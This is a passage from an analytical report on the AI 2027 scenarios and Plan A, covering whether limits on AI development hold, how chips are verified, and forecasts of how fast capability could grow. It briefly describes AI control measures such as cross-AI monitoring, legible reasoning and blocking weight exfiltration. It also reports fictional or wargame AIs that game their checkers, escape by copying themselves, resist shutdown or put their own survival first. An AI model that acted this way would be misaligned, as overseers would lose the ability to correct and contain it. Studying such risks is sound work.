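They must also give up rapid intelligence explosions, in which AIs take over AI research and their abilities rise sharply within months. Both governments set a ceiling on what models may be able to do, and raise it at the same time and rate. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The scenario presents this as desirable because a few chief executives or one president could otherwise control all the most capable AIs.

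OpenBrain kept Agent-2's abilities within a small circle. Under Plan A, its competitors and the Chinese government would know about them too.

### Finding the chips

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Only a few firms design advanced AI chips and a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow new chips from the factory. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors trace many of the others through customer records. Alexander reports the authors' estimate that this would locate 98.5 per cent of them. Each country then moves its chips into licensed data centres that the other can audit.

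The authors calculate that if a secret project had only the 1.5 per cent of chips that remained hidden, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The deal can't last for ever, partly because such a project could eventually catch up. The governments need to get what they want out of the deal before that happens, and before better chips and algorithms let someone train a dangerous model on university equipment.

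The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years to prepare. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars, and that monitoring would then add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

### When a model turns out better than expected

In the mid-2030s the two countries pause at "top-expert-dominating AI", the scenario's term for AI that does the work of the best human experts more cheaply and much faster. Without the deal, AI would have advanced from this level to superintelligence in only two months. With it, the step takes several years, and the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

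Kokotajlo also expects shorter pauses along the way, some to restart training with a different architecture. OpenBrain's leaders refused such a pause because they were competing with DeepCent, but under Plan A the rival has to pause too.

The plan's safety case before 2040 rests mainly on control, which means keeping models where they can do little harm even if they have bad goals. It doesn't rely on tests to prove that a model's goals are good. The data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries monitor each model and report anything suspicious to humans. Models also keep reasoning in text that people can read, because no company gains a lead by switching to something faster but harder to read. If a model does escape, its makers are prepared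 to bargain with it. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a true superintelligence, and the authors worry more about a harmful model getting past every safeguard than about any other failure.

The deal could also collapse. By then the world would have far more computing power than in 2029, so a new race would go even faster than the one the deal stopped. The proposed deterrent is "mutually assured compute destruction". America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its in Canada, so each country's centres are within reach of the other's military. If the deal ends, American and Canadian forces move in on the Chinese centres, and China destroys its chips to keep them out of American hands. The same happens in reverse in Mongolia. 80,000 Hours also mentions kill switches that each country would hold over the other's chips.

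Around 2040 the AIs have done enough alignment research for people to trust them. The AIs take final control of matters such as nuclear launches, while human governments continue to decide policy. An intelligence explosion soon follows, but Alexander says he chose this timing for narrative flow and that the AIs should have until 2100 if they want it.

### Plans B, C, D and S

The authors compare Plan A with four other courses the president could take and give a short scenario for each. Under Plan D (for "default" or "do nothing"), the companies keep racing at full speed. Under Plan C, the government imposes only as many guardrails as it can without losing to China, which means a delay of a few months at most. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI projects.

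In the short scenarios for all three plans, America and China try to negotiate and fail, because America won't let China verify that America is keeping its side of the bargain. Both countries keep racing, and under Plan B they come into conflict. The authors don't expect humans to keep effective control if a race continues until AIs become superintelligent.

Plan S shuts down frontier development completely. The authors have some sympathy for it, but think it would plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within a decade or so. They would prefer it to Plan A if they thought the deal would be stable and that more capable AIs would help little with safety research. Their preferred versions of Plan S allow development to resume after several years of planning, which makes the two plans rather similar.

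### Limits in other scenarios

*Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes a slowdown that requires no enforcement. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, differ in whether automated research drives rapid progress or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor or many competitors control the technology. CFG drew on outside experts and had informal contact with other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*.

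Progress levels off in the scenario The Plateau. In 2026 developers run short of useful training data, and their agents learn to fool the software that checks their work instead of doing the tasks well. American investment stalls while Europe builds on open-source models. By 2027 smaller, cheaper models tailored to particular languages and communities run on local machines. In the hopeful ending, A Bright Winter, CFG explores whether a slower, decentralised era could bring resilience and trust.

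The Plateau gives little guidance on whether promises to limit AI development hold, because no company has to give up a model it could have built. Its premise is also contestable. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that predictions of AI progress hitting a wall have a terrible record. He considers AI's inefficient use of data the strongest remaining candidate for such a wall, but thinks it matters less for AI research, where companies can generate data in bulk.

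In another scenario, governments stop only after a disaster. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded Gladstone AI, which wrote a 2024 risk assessment for the US government, described an "AI Chernobyl" to Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. In Jeremie Harris's example, an AI incident cuts off power to 93 million people for a month and two million die. He expects Trump to meet Xi directly afterwards to secure a halt. But he says nobody today has the technology to confirm that China has stopped, so the brothers want Washington to prepare enforcement tools beforehand.

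Governments enforce nearly all of these limits, alone or with a company.

| Scenario | What limits development | Who enforces the limit | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | A vote to slow down, then transfer of rivals' computing power | OpenBrain's Oversight Committee and the President | For a few months |
| *AI 2027* variant with close rivals | An order to terminate Agent-4 | The President | No, because copies have already escaped |
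| Plan A | A shared capability ceiling and open research | The US and China, each regulating its own companies and auditing the other | Yes, until 2040 |
| Plan B | Guardrails, plus sabotage of Chinese projects | The US government | The race continues, with conflict |
| Plan C | Modest guardrails | The US government | Delays the race by a few months at most |
| Plan D | Nothing | Nobody | There is no limit |
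| Plan S | A complete halt | The US and China | The authors think it could collapse within a decade or so |
| The Plateau | Shortage of data and investment | Nobody | Progress slows by itself |
| "AI Chernobyl" | A pause after mass deaths | Trump and Xi | Uncertain without better verification |

### Why no company stops alone

No company in these scenarios keeps a promise by itself when doing so puts it at a disadvantage to rivals that carry on. OpenBrain comes closest in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, but it shares the decision with government officials. The AI Futures Project explains that it doesn't expect whoever is ahead to have much of a lead or to slow down unilaterally.

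Kokotajlo tested this view on an audience of about 100 people, about 40 per cent of whom worked at leading AI companies. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra* (2026), he asked for a show of hands on how far ahead a company would be when it had fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, which leaves one month for safety work. This is weak evidence, but many of these people had inside knowledge of the companies.

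Kokotajlo thinks aligning a superintelligence would probably take more than a year. If he is right, a company that gave up its entire three-month lead would still run out of time, so one company's promise to slow down would not be enough, even if the company kept it.

The authors also suggest a less flattering reason. Their best guess is that the chief executives of the leading companies understand the danger and continue anyway, perhaps because each sees himself as a lesser evil than his rivals or Xi Jinping. They expect these companies to oppose Plan A strongly and to find reasons to believe that the best strategy for humanity is one that leaves them with the power. According to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, Kokotajlo also told the *Washington Post* that companies would dislike having to open their internal models to the public.

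### Could governments agree to it?

Semafor's *View* compared Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is more specific. In the story, an alarmed president quickly compels the laboratories to cooperate, reorganises their computing power and binds the country to a decade-long agreement. Friedman objects that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, and the owners could fight the president in court. Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it.

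The authors largely concede that Plan A is unlikely, putting the chance of it or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe would remain even then. Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo defends the plan as the least bad option he knows of, and hopes the idea will already be familiar when a president eventually panics about AI.

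He also pictures an arrangement looser than a treaty, like the one in the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff coordinated constantly although their countries had recently been enemies and the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project. Such an arrangement might not need Senate approval, but a later president could abandon it more easily, and Plan A needs about three presidential terms to work.

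Since publishing the plan, Kokotajlo has come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing American progress would also slow Chinese progress, which draws heavily on it. One early measure would require companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research. The United States would be adopting this limit alone and holding back its own research, though its companies would have no choice about it.

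### Would the deal be desirable?

Several critics called the chip rules a "global panopticon". In his reply, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander tells of a Washington insider who kept proposing ordinary regulation to technologists and being told that only a world dictatorship could enforce it. He admits he can't trace the story. Plan A's inspectors track chips and audit research centres, which is far from watching everyone. It is harder to say what the governments would do with their new powers.

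*AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?* welcomes open research but argues that Plan A contains only half a deal. The plan has a lot of detail on making computing power visible and letting each side destroy the other's, but almost none on how the two governments would decide what to permit. This criticism is supported by a passage from the plan, quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, in which the two sides will talk if one dislikes something it sees and "perhaps agree to ban it".

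Plan A makes it much easier to measure a dangerous ability, and a developer could hardly explain it away with two rival governments looking at the same research. But the plan could still fail at the decision step of an if-then commitment, as OpenBrain did. If China thought a new model was too dangerous and the United States thought it was fine, both sides would know that they disagreed, but they would have to settle the matter under the threat of destroying each other's data centres. Perhaps that threat would make them careful.

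A commenter defending Plan A replied that governments could turn any of the proposed plans authoritarian, and that only Plan S was arguably less worrying on surveillance. The commenter was willing to drop the ban on open weights and to let more customers use AI without the provider keeping records, and thought the plan would still work with those changes.

Other readers reject the premise. In the story, the economy grows about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, and a few years later only 8 per cent of Americans have paid jobs. A "citizen's dividend" reaches $1.6 million per person in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds a key premise plainly absurd and dismisses the whole scenario on that basis. Alexander accepts part of this reasoning. He writes that if AI brings only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything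 and none of this matters much. It would still matter to a government that had spent years auditing every data centre unnecessarily. The unofficial summary also expresses regret that the scenario includes little about slower progress.

### Could anyone check compliance?

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a complete nuclear test ban in 1963. Moscow had offered three on-site inspections a year, but Washington wanted seven because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* uses this case to warn about AI agreements in general. Closer inspection gives more assurance but makes espionage easier. Restricting what inspectors see protects secrets, but it leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more inspections.

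Total research transparency partly avoids this problem, since companies that have already published their methods have fewer secrets for an inspector to steal. They would still have to protect their weights and their customers' data.

*Proving the Negative* also points out that a country expecting a decisive advantage from its lead has little reason to accept monitoring. In Plan A, that country is the United States. Kokotajlo answers that AI is unlike nuclear weapons, which rarely threaten the country that owns them and are of little use in domestic politics. An American superintelligence might turn on Americans or help somebody end their democracy, so the leading country has its own reasons to want a deal. This argument will persuade only a president who already takes those dangers seriously.

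A reader commented on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that a secret team might discover a much more efficient, brain-like architecture and need far fewer chips than the plan assumes. The reply was that such sudden improvements have rarely worked with much less computing power than the leading companies use. If a secret team did make such a discovery, its model could escape the chip inspectors, as HQU did in Gwern's story when it fell below the Taipei Entente's threshold.

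The authors accept that Plan A would become slower, riskier and more expensive if verification proves harder to develop than expected, but they would still choose it. Larsen, one of the authors, sets stricter conditions for the plan's large build-up of data centres, supporting it only if secret projects are a serious concern, inspectors can reliably monitor the centres, and both sides can reliably destroy them when the deal ends. If the centres could not be reliably destroyed, a failed deal would leave both countries racing with much more computing power than they had in 2029.

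## How did the authors decide what a company would do?

In Plan A, America makes only good choices because the authors decided in advance that it would. *AI 2027* instead tries to predict what a company like OpenBrain would do, using trend lines, war games, feedback from outside readers and Daniel Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. Its authors call the task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027. They still think it is worth attempting, just as the American military finds it worth gaming out a conflict over Taiwan.

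### Writing the story twice

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. The slowdown ending went through several versions.

A writer who works forwards, without knowing the ending, has to ask what the company's managers would do with what they know at the time. This helps prevent a common kind of cheating, in which a writer who knows that the company must lose control in October makes its managers careless in September. The protection is imperfect, because the authors had already been through the story once when they started the second draft.

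Besides running the 25 or so tabletop exercises, the authors received comments from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. They consider their forecasts for 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than the later ones, because they could mostly extend straight trend lines in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027 they think events could plausibly run about five times slower or faster than in the story.

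Nobody has a trend line for predicting how executives behave. In his takeaways for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists five research supplements, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security, and credits them with turning a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". The security supplement covers some of the company's choices, but none of the five is mainly about how its leaders decide. The portrayal of OpenBrain's conduct therefore has less research behind it than the portrayal of its models.

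Kokotajlo's experience inside a leading AI company fills part of the gap, since few forecasters have worked in one. But he saw only one company, and he left it over safety concerns. A sceptic might expect him to remember its lapses better than its restraint, though someone who had stayed would have reasons to favour the company.

A 2025 column in The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, called the resulting scenario "rigorously researched science fiction". Jasmine Sun put a similar criticism to Kokotajlo in an interview. He recalled an exercise in which people wrote stories about the future. Some described a day in a character's life in 2035, perhaps spent talking to an AI husband. Others, including him, wrote a dated timeline that started in the present. Most fiction, he said, exists to entertain or to prove a point. His distinction depends on the writer's intent, so it can't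 reassure a reader who suspects that the writer also had a point to prove.

### What players do with an AI company

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, describes one of the *AI 2027* team's exercises, which he played after the story came out. A dozen people took part, in roles that included a US President and his chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

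In that exercise, AI improves at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, regardless of what the players think of that pace. The game can therefore show what people might do after such a jump, but not whether the jump is plausible.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the exercises help because each participant pursues the goals of one role. A single author may have a rival overlook an obvious move to serve the plot, but a person playing that rival has no reason to overlook it. The method still depends on what the players think of, and Kokotajlo has admitted that nobody in the exercises tried the ways of resisting a shutdown that readers later suggested for Agent-4.

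The best-documented evidence about players comes from a different game, Intelligence Rising. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet or Tencent. They race to build radically transformative AI, which would give its owner a real or apparent decisive advantage over everyone else. Each turn represents two years, and teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. In each turn, a team gets only two policy actions and divides its research effort among the technologies on a predefined tree, some of which make AI safer.

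The company teams talk about safety a great deal and spend a fair amount of time persuading both governments that it matters. But they put most of their research effort into making AI more capable, sometimes secretly, and try to get governments to pay for all or part of the safety work. Near the end they rush to develop the safety technologies they have neglected. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the final system the choice of waiting, but no team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern.

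Teams might sometimes choose to wait even though none did in 43 games. If they waited 7 per cent of the time, and each game were an independent trial, there would still be a 4 per cent chance of seeing no delays (0.93 to the power of 43). The games weren't fully independent either, since they shared a set of rules and a small group of facilitators. The findings are the impressions of the three senior facilitators, who helped to design the game and whose recollections an expert drew out in a structured session.

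Agreements also did badly. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or build the final system together, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Cheating was harder if the teams had put more effort into verification, which gives some support to Plan A's emphasis on inspections. In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

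Gruetzemacher and colleagues link the companies' neglect of safety partly to the game's victory conditions, so Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) went too far in reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. Players know what counts as winning, and the game ends soon after somebody wins. A real company carries on, and its executives may face lawsuits, resignations and a ruined reputation. But executives may also gain a fortune and a place in history by going first, an incentive the players don't have. It's hard to tell whether real companies would be more or less careful than the players.

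The players were also mostly Americans and Europeans, who were more comfortable playing Western roles than Chinese ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues aren't sure that this comfort made the portrayals more accurate. Even American players had trouble switching between playing presidents of different parties.

The games are better evidence that a company can behave like OpenBrain without reckless or ignorant leaders. Many players came from backgrounds in which people know about AI safety, and they raced anyway when they played a company with a rival close behind. No number of games with volunteers can settle how often real leaders would do the same.

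Some exercises go wrong before anyone decides whether to race. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which participants struggled to say when AI-enabled cyberattacks stop being a routine problem and become a national crisis. They also had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks. In terms of an if-then commitment, their trouble began with recognising that a threshold had been crossed. The state in the exercise had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure. In the second turn, a competitor appeared with an equally capable open-weight model (one anyone can download) and few safety constraints, and the participants lost the leverage they had had in the first turn.

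### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project also wants people who propose AI policies to test them through what it calls scenario scrutiny. They would write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and keep asking what happens next. If nobody can write one in which the policy solves the hard problems, the project considers that a serious warning sign.

The AI Futures Project gives the example of a law that makes AI companies liable for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to choose between relying on a possibly misaligned Agent-4 and losing its lead to DeepCent, and the prospect of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could object that liability should be tested against a scenario in which courts still exist to make companies pay. The AI Futures Project accepts that objection, because the two sides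 can then argue about which scenario is more plausible.

Part of the test is whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. A treaty fails this test if the story assumes that countries won't look for ways out of it. The authors found a similar fault in a draft of Plan A. They wanted the United States and China to pause before either had a superhuman coder, then noticed that much of the equipment for verifying a pause didn't exist, so they added an emergency programme to develop it.

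An if-then commitment can go through the same test. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer, promises that if a model can do a week of a researcher's work unaided, the company will stop using it for research until outside examiners approve the monitoring. In June a model reaches that level, and Larkfield stops using it. But Larkfield hasn't hired any examiners, and finding some and giving them access to its code takes two months. The model had been tripling the speed of research, so Larkfield makes two months of progress when it could have made six. A rival one month behind, which has made no such promise, has an equally good model in July and puts it to use. Larkfield's chief executive now has a strong reason to decide that fixing bugs doesn't count as research, and the company starts using the model to fix bugs.

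So Larkfield rewrites the promise to cover all work on the company's code, and it hires the examiners in January, long before any model is near the threshold. The examiners need one week, in which Larkfield loses two weeks of ordinary progress. A company with a month's lead might accept that. If the examiners say no, however, Larkfield is stuck for months, and the rival overtakes it unless the rival has made the same promise. The rival might sign while it is behind, then find a reason to break the promise once it catches up. The second version is better than the first, but it still depends on somebody who can hold the rival to its promise.

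Passing this test doesn't make a policy good. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a building firm submits with its bid. The client is right to require one but may still choose another firm.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that governments often act on ego and whim, citing Trump's tariffs. Kokotajlo replied that he doesn't claim the world is in equilibrium. If a plan works only when some major actor defies its own incentives, he counts that against the plan, but he would accept a good argument that the actor will do so. Another reader pointed out that every scenario rests on an unstated assumption about who has the authority to pause, and that many would fail because nobody has it. The complaint is also fair for the Larkfield story, where it is unclear whether the chief executive could overrule the examiners.

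### Eight likely steps

A story can be unlikely even if every step in it is likely. If a story has eight steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given that the earlier steps happened, the chance of all eight happening is only about 17 per cent.

People often estimate the chance of each step separately, without asking how the earlier steps would change it. Multiplying these estimates is correct only if the steps are independent, and OpenBrain's decisions probably aren't, because fear of DeepCent influences so many of them. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that a company's leaders believe a rival is close. If they do, each of eight decisions has a 95 per cent chance of being reckless. If they don't, each has a 35 per cent chance. Overall, each decision has an 80 per cent chance of being reckless (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35). The chance that all eight are reckless is about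 50 per cent (0.75 × 0.95⁸, plus a tiny amount for the other case), which is three times the 17 per cent you would get by treating them as independent (0.8⁸).

Because of this dependence, the whole story becomes implausible without the close rival, as the chance of eight reckless decisions in a row is then about 0.02 per cent. It therefore makes more sense to argue about whether the race is realistic than about any one of OpenBrain's decisions. Critics have questioned the race's realism, as well as the forecast's numbers and the company's character.

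The AI Futures Project agrees that its best guess may not be very likely. It explains that a scenario has to follow one path, and that a sentence such as "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" would be awkward. It advises people to choose policies that would also work in many other futures, and it writes several scenarios with different starting points partly for this reason.

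### Stories that are easy to believe

Scott Alexander volunteered to rewrite the team's material in an engaging style, and his co-authors credit him with the fun parts. His rewrite helped *AI 2027* find readers, but it may also have made the story seem more probable than it is. People rate an event as more likely if they can easily imagine it, an effect psychologists call the simulation heuristic. The AI Futures Project raises this problem and warns that writers can grow more confident in their own scenarios while remaining confused about whatever they glossed over. It recommends footnotes, supplements and outside reviewers, and argues that abstract proposals leave even more confusion unresolved.

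A related danger is anchoring, in which a first estimate shapes every later one. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020), on scenario planning, warns that this is more likely when planners rely on a single scenario. The year 2027 may be an example. When a reader complained that Kokotajlo had told everyone there were a year or two left, he answered that his own median had been 2028 and that Eli Lifland's had been 2030 or 2032, as he recalled. The reader replied that 2027 had still become the group's claim to fame. The reader has a point, since the year is in the title.

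*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science, combines six critical uncertainties about AI in different ways to produce five contrasting scenarios. Its authors expect the real future to contain elements of each. They left out any new action by the British government so that officials can add a policy and see what it would change.

A scenario may also help cause the events it describes, an effect that Sarma and colleagues include among the limitations of current forecasting methods. For example, an executive who reads that no company will pause has more reason to expect rivals to carry on, and therefore more reason to carry on too. In a footnote to *AI 2027*, the authors deny that they are trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope that what they depict won't happen.

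Writers can't control what readers take from a scenario. Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. He may have had that concern about China before he read the paper, and he didn't rule out a pause, so the exchange is weak evidence that the scenario did harm or good.

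The authors' broader defence is that concrete predictions can be publicly shown to be wrong. They encouraged critics to state their disagreements and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, so that people could later work out who was right. Predictions about test scores and dates are the easiest to check. Predictions about what a company's leaders do with a worrying internal result are harder, because outsiders can check them only if the company, a regulator or a whistleblower reveals what happened.

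## Could capability jump as fast as the stories say?

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, tests its models for dangerous abilities every six months. At the normal speed of AI research, its newest model is never more than six months of progress ahead of the last one it tested. At twice that speed the gap can reach a year, which good planning could probably cover, so an if-then commitment might still work. In *AI 2027*, algorithms improve 25 times as fast as normal by August 2027. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, overall progress is then about 13 times as fast (half of 25, plus half of 1), and the gap can reach six and a half years. It is hard to see how an if-then commitment could work with a gap that large.

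### A century of research in ten months

The takeoff forecast, a supplement to *AI 2027*, divides the route from automated coding to superintelligence into three stages. For each stage, it estimates how long human researchers would need without AI help or extra computing power, and then how much the AIs available at that point would speed up the work. These speed multipliers differ slightly from the month-by-month ones in the story.

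| Stage | Time at human speed | Progress multiplier, start to end | Time with AI doing the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | About 4 years | 5 to 25 | About 5 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | About 19 years | 25 to 250 | About 3½ months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | About 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | About 2 months |

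A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at AI research than the best human. In the last column's calculation, the multiplier grows by the same percentage with every year's worth of research. On these numbers, AIs do about 118 years of human work in a little over ten months.

AI 2027's takeoff forecast relies on judgement beyond the superhuman coder because there were no trend lines to extend. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the 95 years is a guess about how much work remains. The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 are also guesses.

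A mistake about the multipliers could matter far more than a mistake about the 95 years. If the last stage needed 190 years of human work instead of 95, the AIs would take about two months longer. If the multiplier stopped rising at 25, the middle stage would take nine months, the last nearly four years, and the whole route about five years. The argument over a one-year takeoff is therefore largely about whether research can go hundreds of times faster than it does now.

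The most obvious obstacle is the wait for experiments to run, which *AI 2027* already allows for in the case of Agent-4. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) adds another delay to its forecasting model, the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software. It reports that this makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Sable's overnight leap would be even harder to produce in such a forecasting model.

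### A curve that reaches infinity

The takeoff forecast starts when a superhuman coder exists, and a separate timelines model estimates when that will be. One of its two methods uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This method started with a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025, at 80 per cent success, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Forecasters extended the trend to the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need, which one put at six weeks of work and another at ten years.

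The forecast gave roughly equal weight to two curves. On the exponential curve, the horizon always takes the same time to double. On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.65, and so on. A computational physicist who went through the code pointed out that these times form a geometric series that adds up to 4.5 / (1 − 0.9), or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that period, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, wherever it started.

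Going from 15-minute tasks to six-week tasks takes about ten doublings, which the superexponential curve completes in 29 months. If the models of 2025 could manage only tasks of 15 billionths of a second, they would need about 46 doublings, which the curve would complete in just under 45 months. Starting 60 billion times worse would add only 15 months, compared with more than 13 years on the exponential curve.

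So the superexponential forecast depends mostly on the first doubling time and the 10 per cent, and hardly at all on how capable today's models are. The forecast also used a fixed value for the 10 per cent but a range for other inputs.

The curve isn't absurd, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its own mistakes might find a two-year task no harder than a one-year task, and its horizon would then have no real limit. The physicist accepted that such a curve could be a fair approximation over a short period, but objected that the authors hadn't shown why progress should follow this particular one.

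Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, checked the critique for errors before it came out and agreed with part of it. He dropped an argument about companies releasing models sooner after training, which, if anything, pointed towards slower progress. A newer version of the model also gave a range for the 10 per cent figure. The team later admitted that a curve on a graph it had shared contained an error.

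By August 2026, Lifland and his co-authors themselves said the time-horizon method had huge weaknesses, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated a starting uplift of 2, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, which is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to fire all its human engineers. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

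This method is easier to argue with, because a reader can see how each number affects the result. But nobody knows the present uplift very well. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. They also cite an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 that averaged 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, the automated coder arrives in spring 2029 if the uplift is 1.2 and in autumn 2027 if it is 4.

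### Fiction, or a normal technology

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI, objected more bluntly that *AI 2027* is fiction. The later parts are open to that objection because they rest on guesses about machines that don't exist, but the scenario's numbers for 2025 can already be compared with what happened.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, disagree with the story's premise. They regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, which changes society slowly because people and organisations take a long time to adopt it. A hospital has to test a new tool, train its staff and work out who is liable for mistakes, and a more capable model doesn't speed up any of this much.

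Their argument is stronger against the parts of *AI 2027* in which robots and AI advisers transform the economy within a year or two. It is weaker against the takeoff, which happens inside one company whose staff are experts in the product and need no customer's permission to use it. The takeoff would be slow only if something held back research itself. One possibility is that AI is much better at tidy problems than at real work. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's time-horizon tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Research also involves decisions that lack these qualities, such as which experiment should get a month of the company's chips.

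### Behind schedule in 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared the speed of progress on each measure with the speed in the story, and concluded that real progress was running at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A note they added in July raised this to about 75 per cent, and in August they put it at 70 to 90 per cent.

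The predictions varied in accuracy. *AI 2027* predicted that the best model would score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. AI sped up research less than predicted, mainly because the authors later concluded that they had overestimated the effect at the start of 2025.

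The overall figure depends on how the authors combined these results. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 per cent in February instead of 65, though they considered that a worse indicator. The error in the old graph also matters, because coding time horizons had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from their 2025 model but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph.

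If progress continued at 65 per cent of the story's speed, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly from then on, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Two years is much longer than Sable's one night, and a developer could do a lot of testing in that time. But the predictions for 2025 cover the period before AI is supposed to speed up research very much, so checking them can show whether the forecast of ordinary progress was too optimistic, but not whether the takeoff would happen.

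### What METR measured inside Anthropic

METR published evidence about the takeoff itself on 5 November 2026, after its staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

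The main public evidence is a score that combines results from many tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes one such index, and Anthropic has its own version. METR found that Anthropic's score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's data included models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October, according to the Indian Express. Including them raises the estimate, since Anthropic's own figure without them was 1.7. Kokotajlo had worried about this situation, in which the public judges the speed of progress from older models.

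The 1.9 figure depends on how the analyst calculates it. Other reasonable choices gave METR values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were a fifth higher than METR's baseline, the figure would fall to about 1.6.

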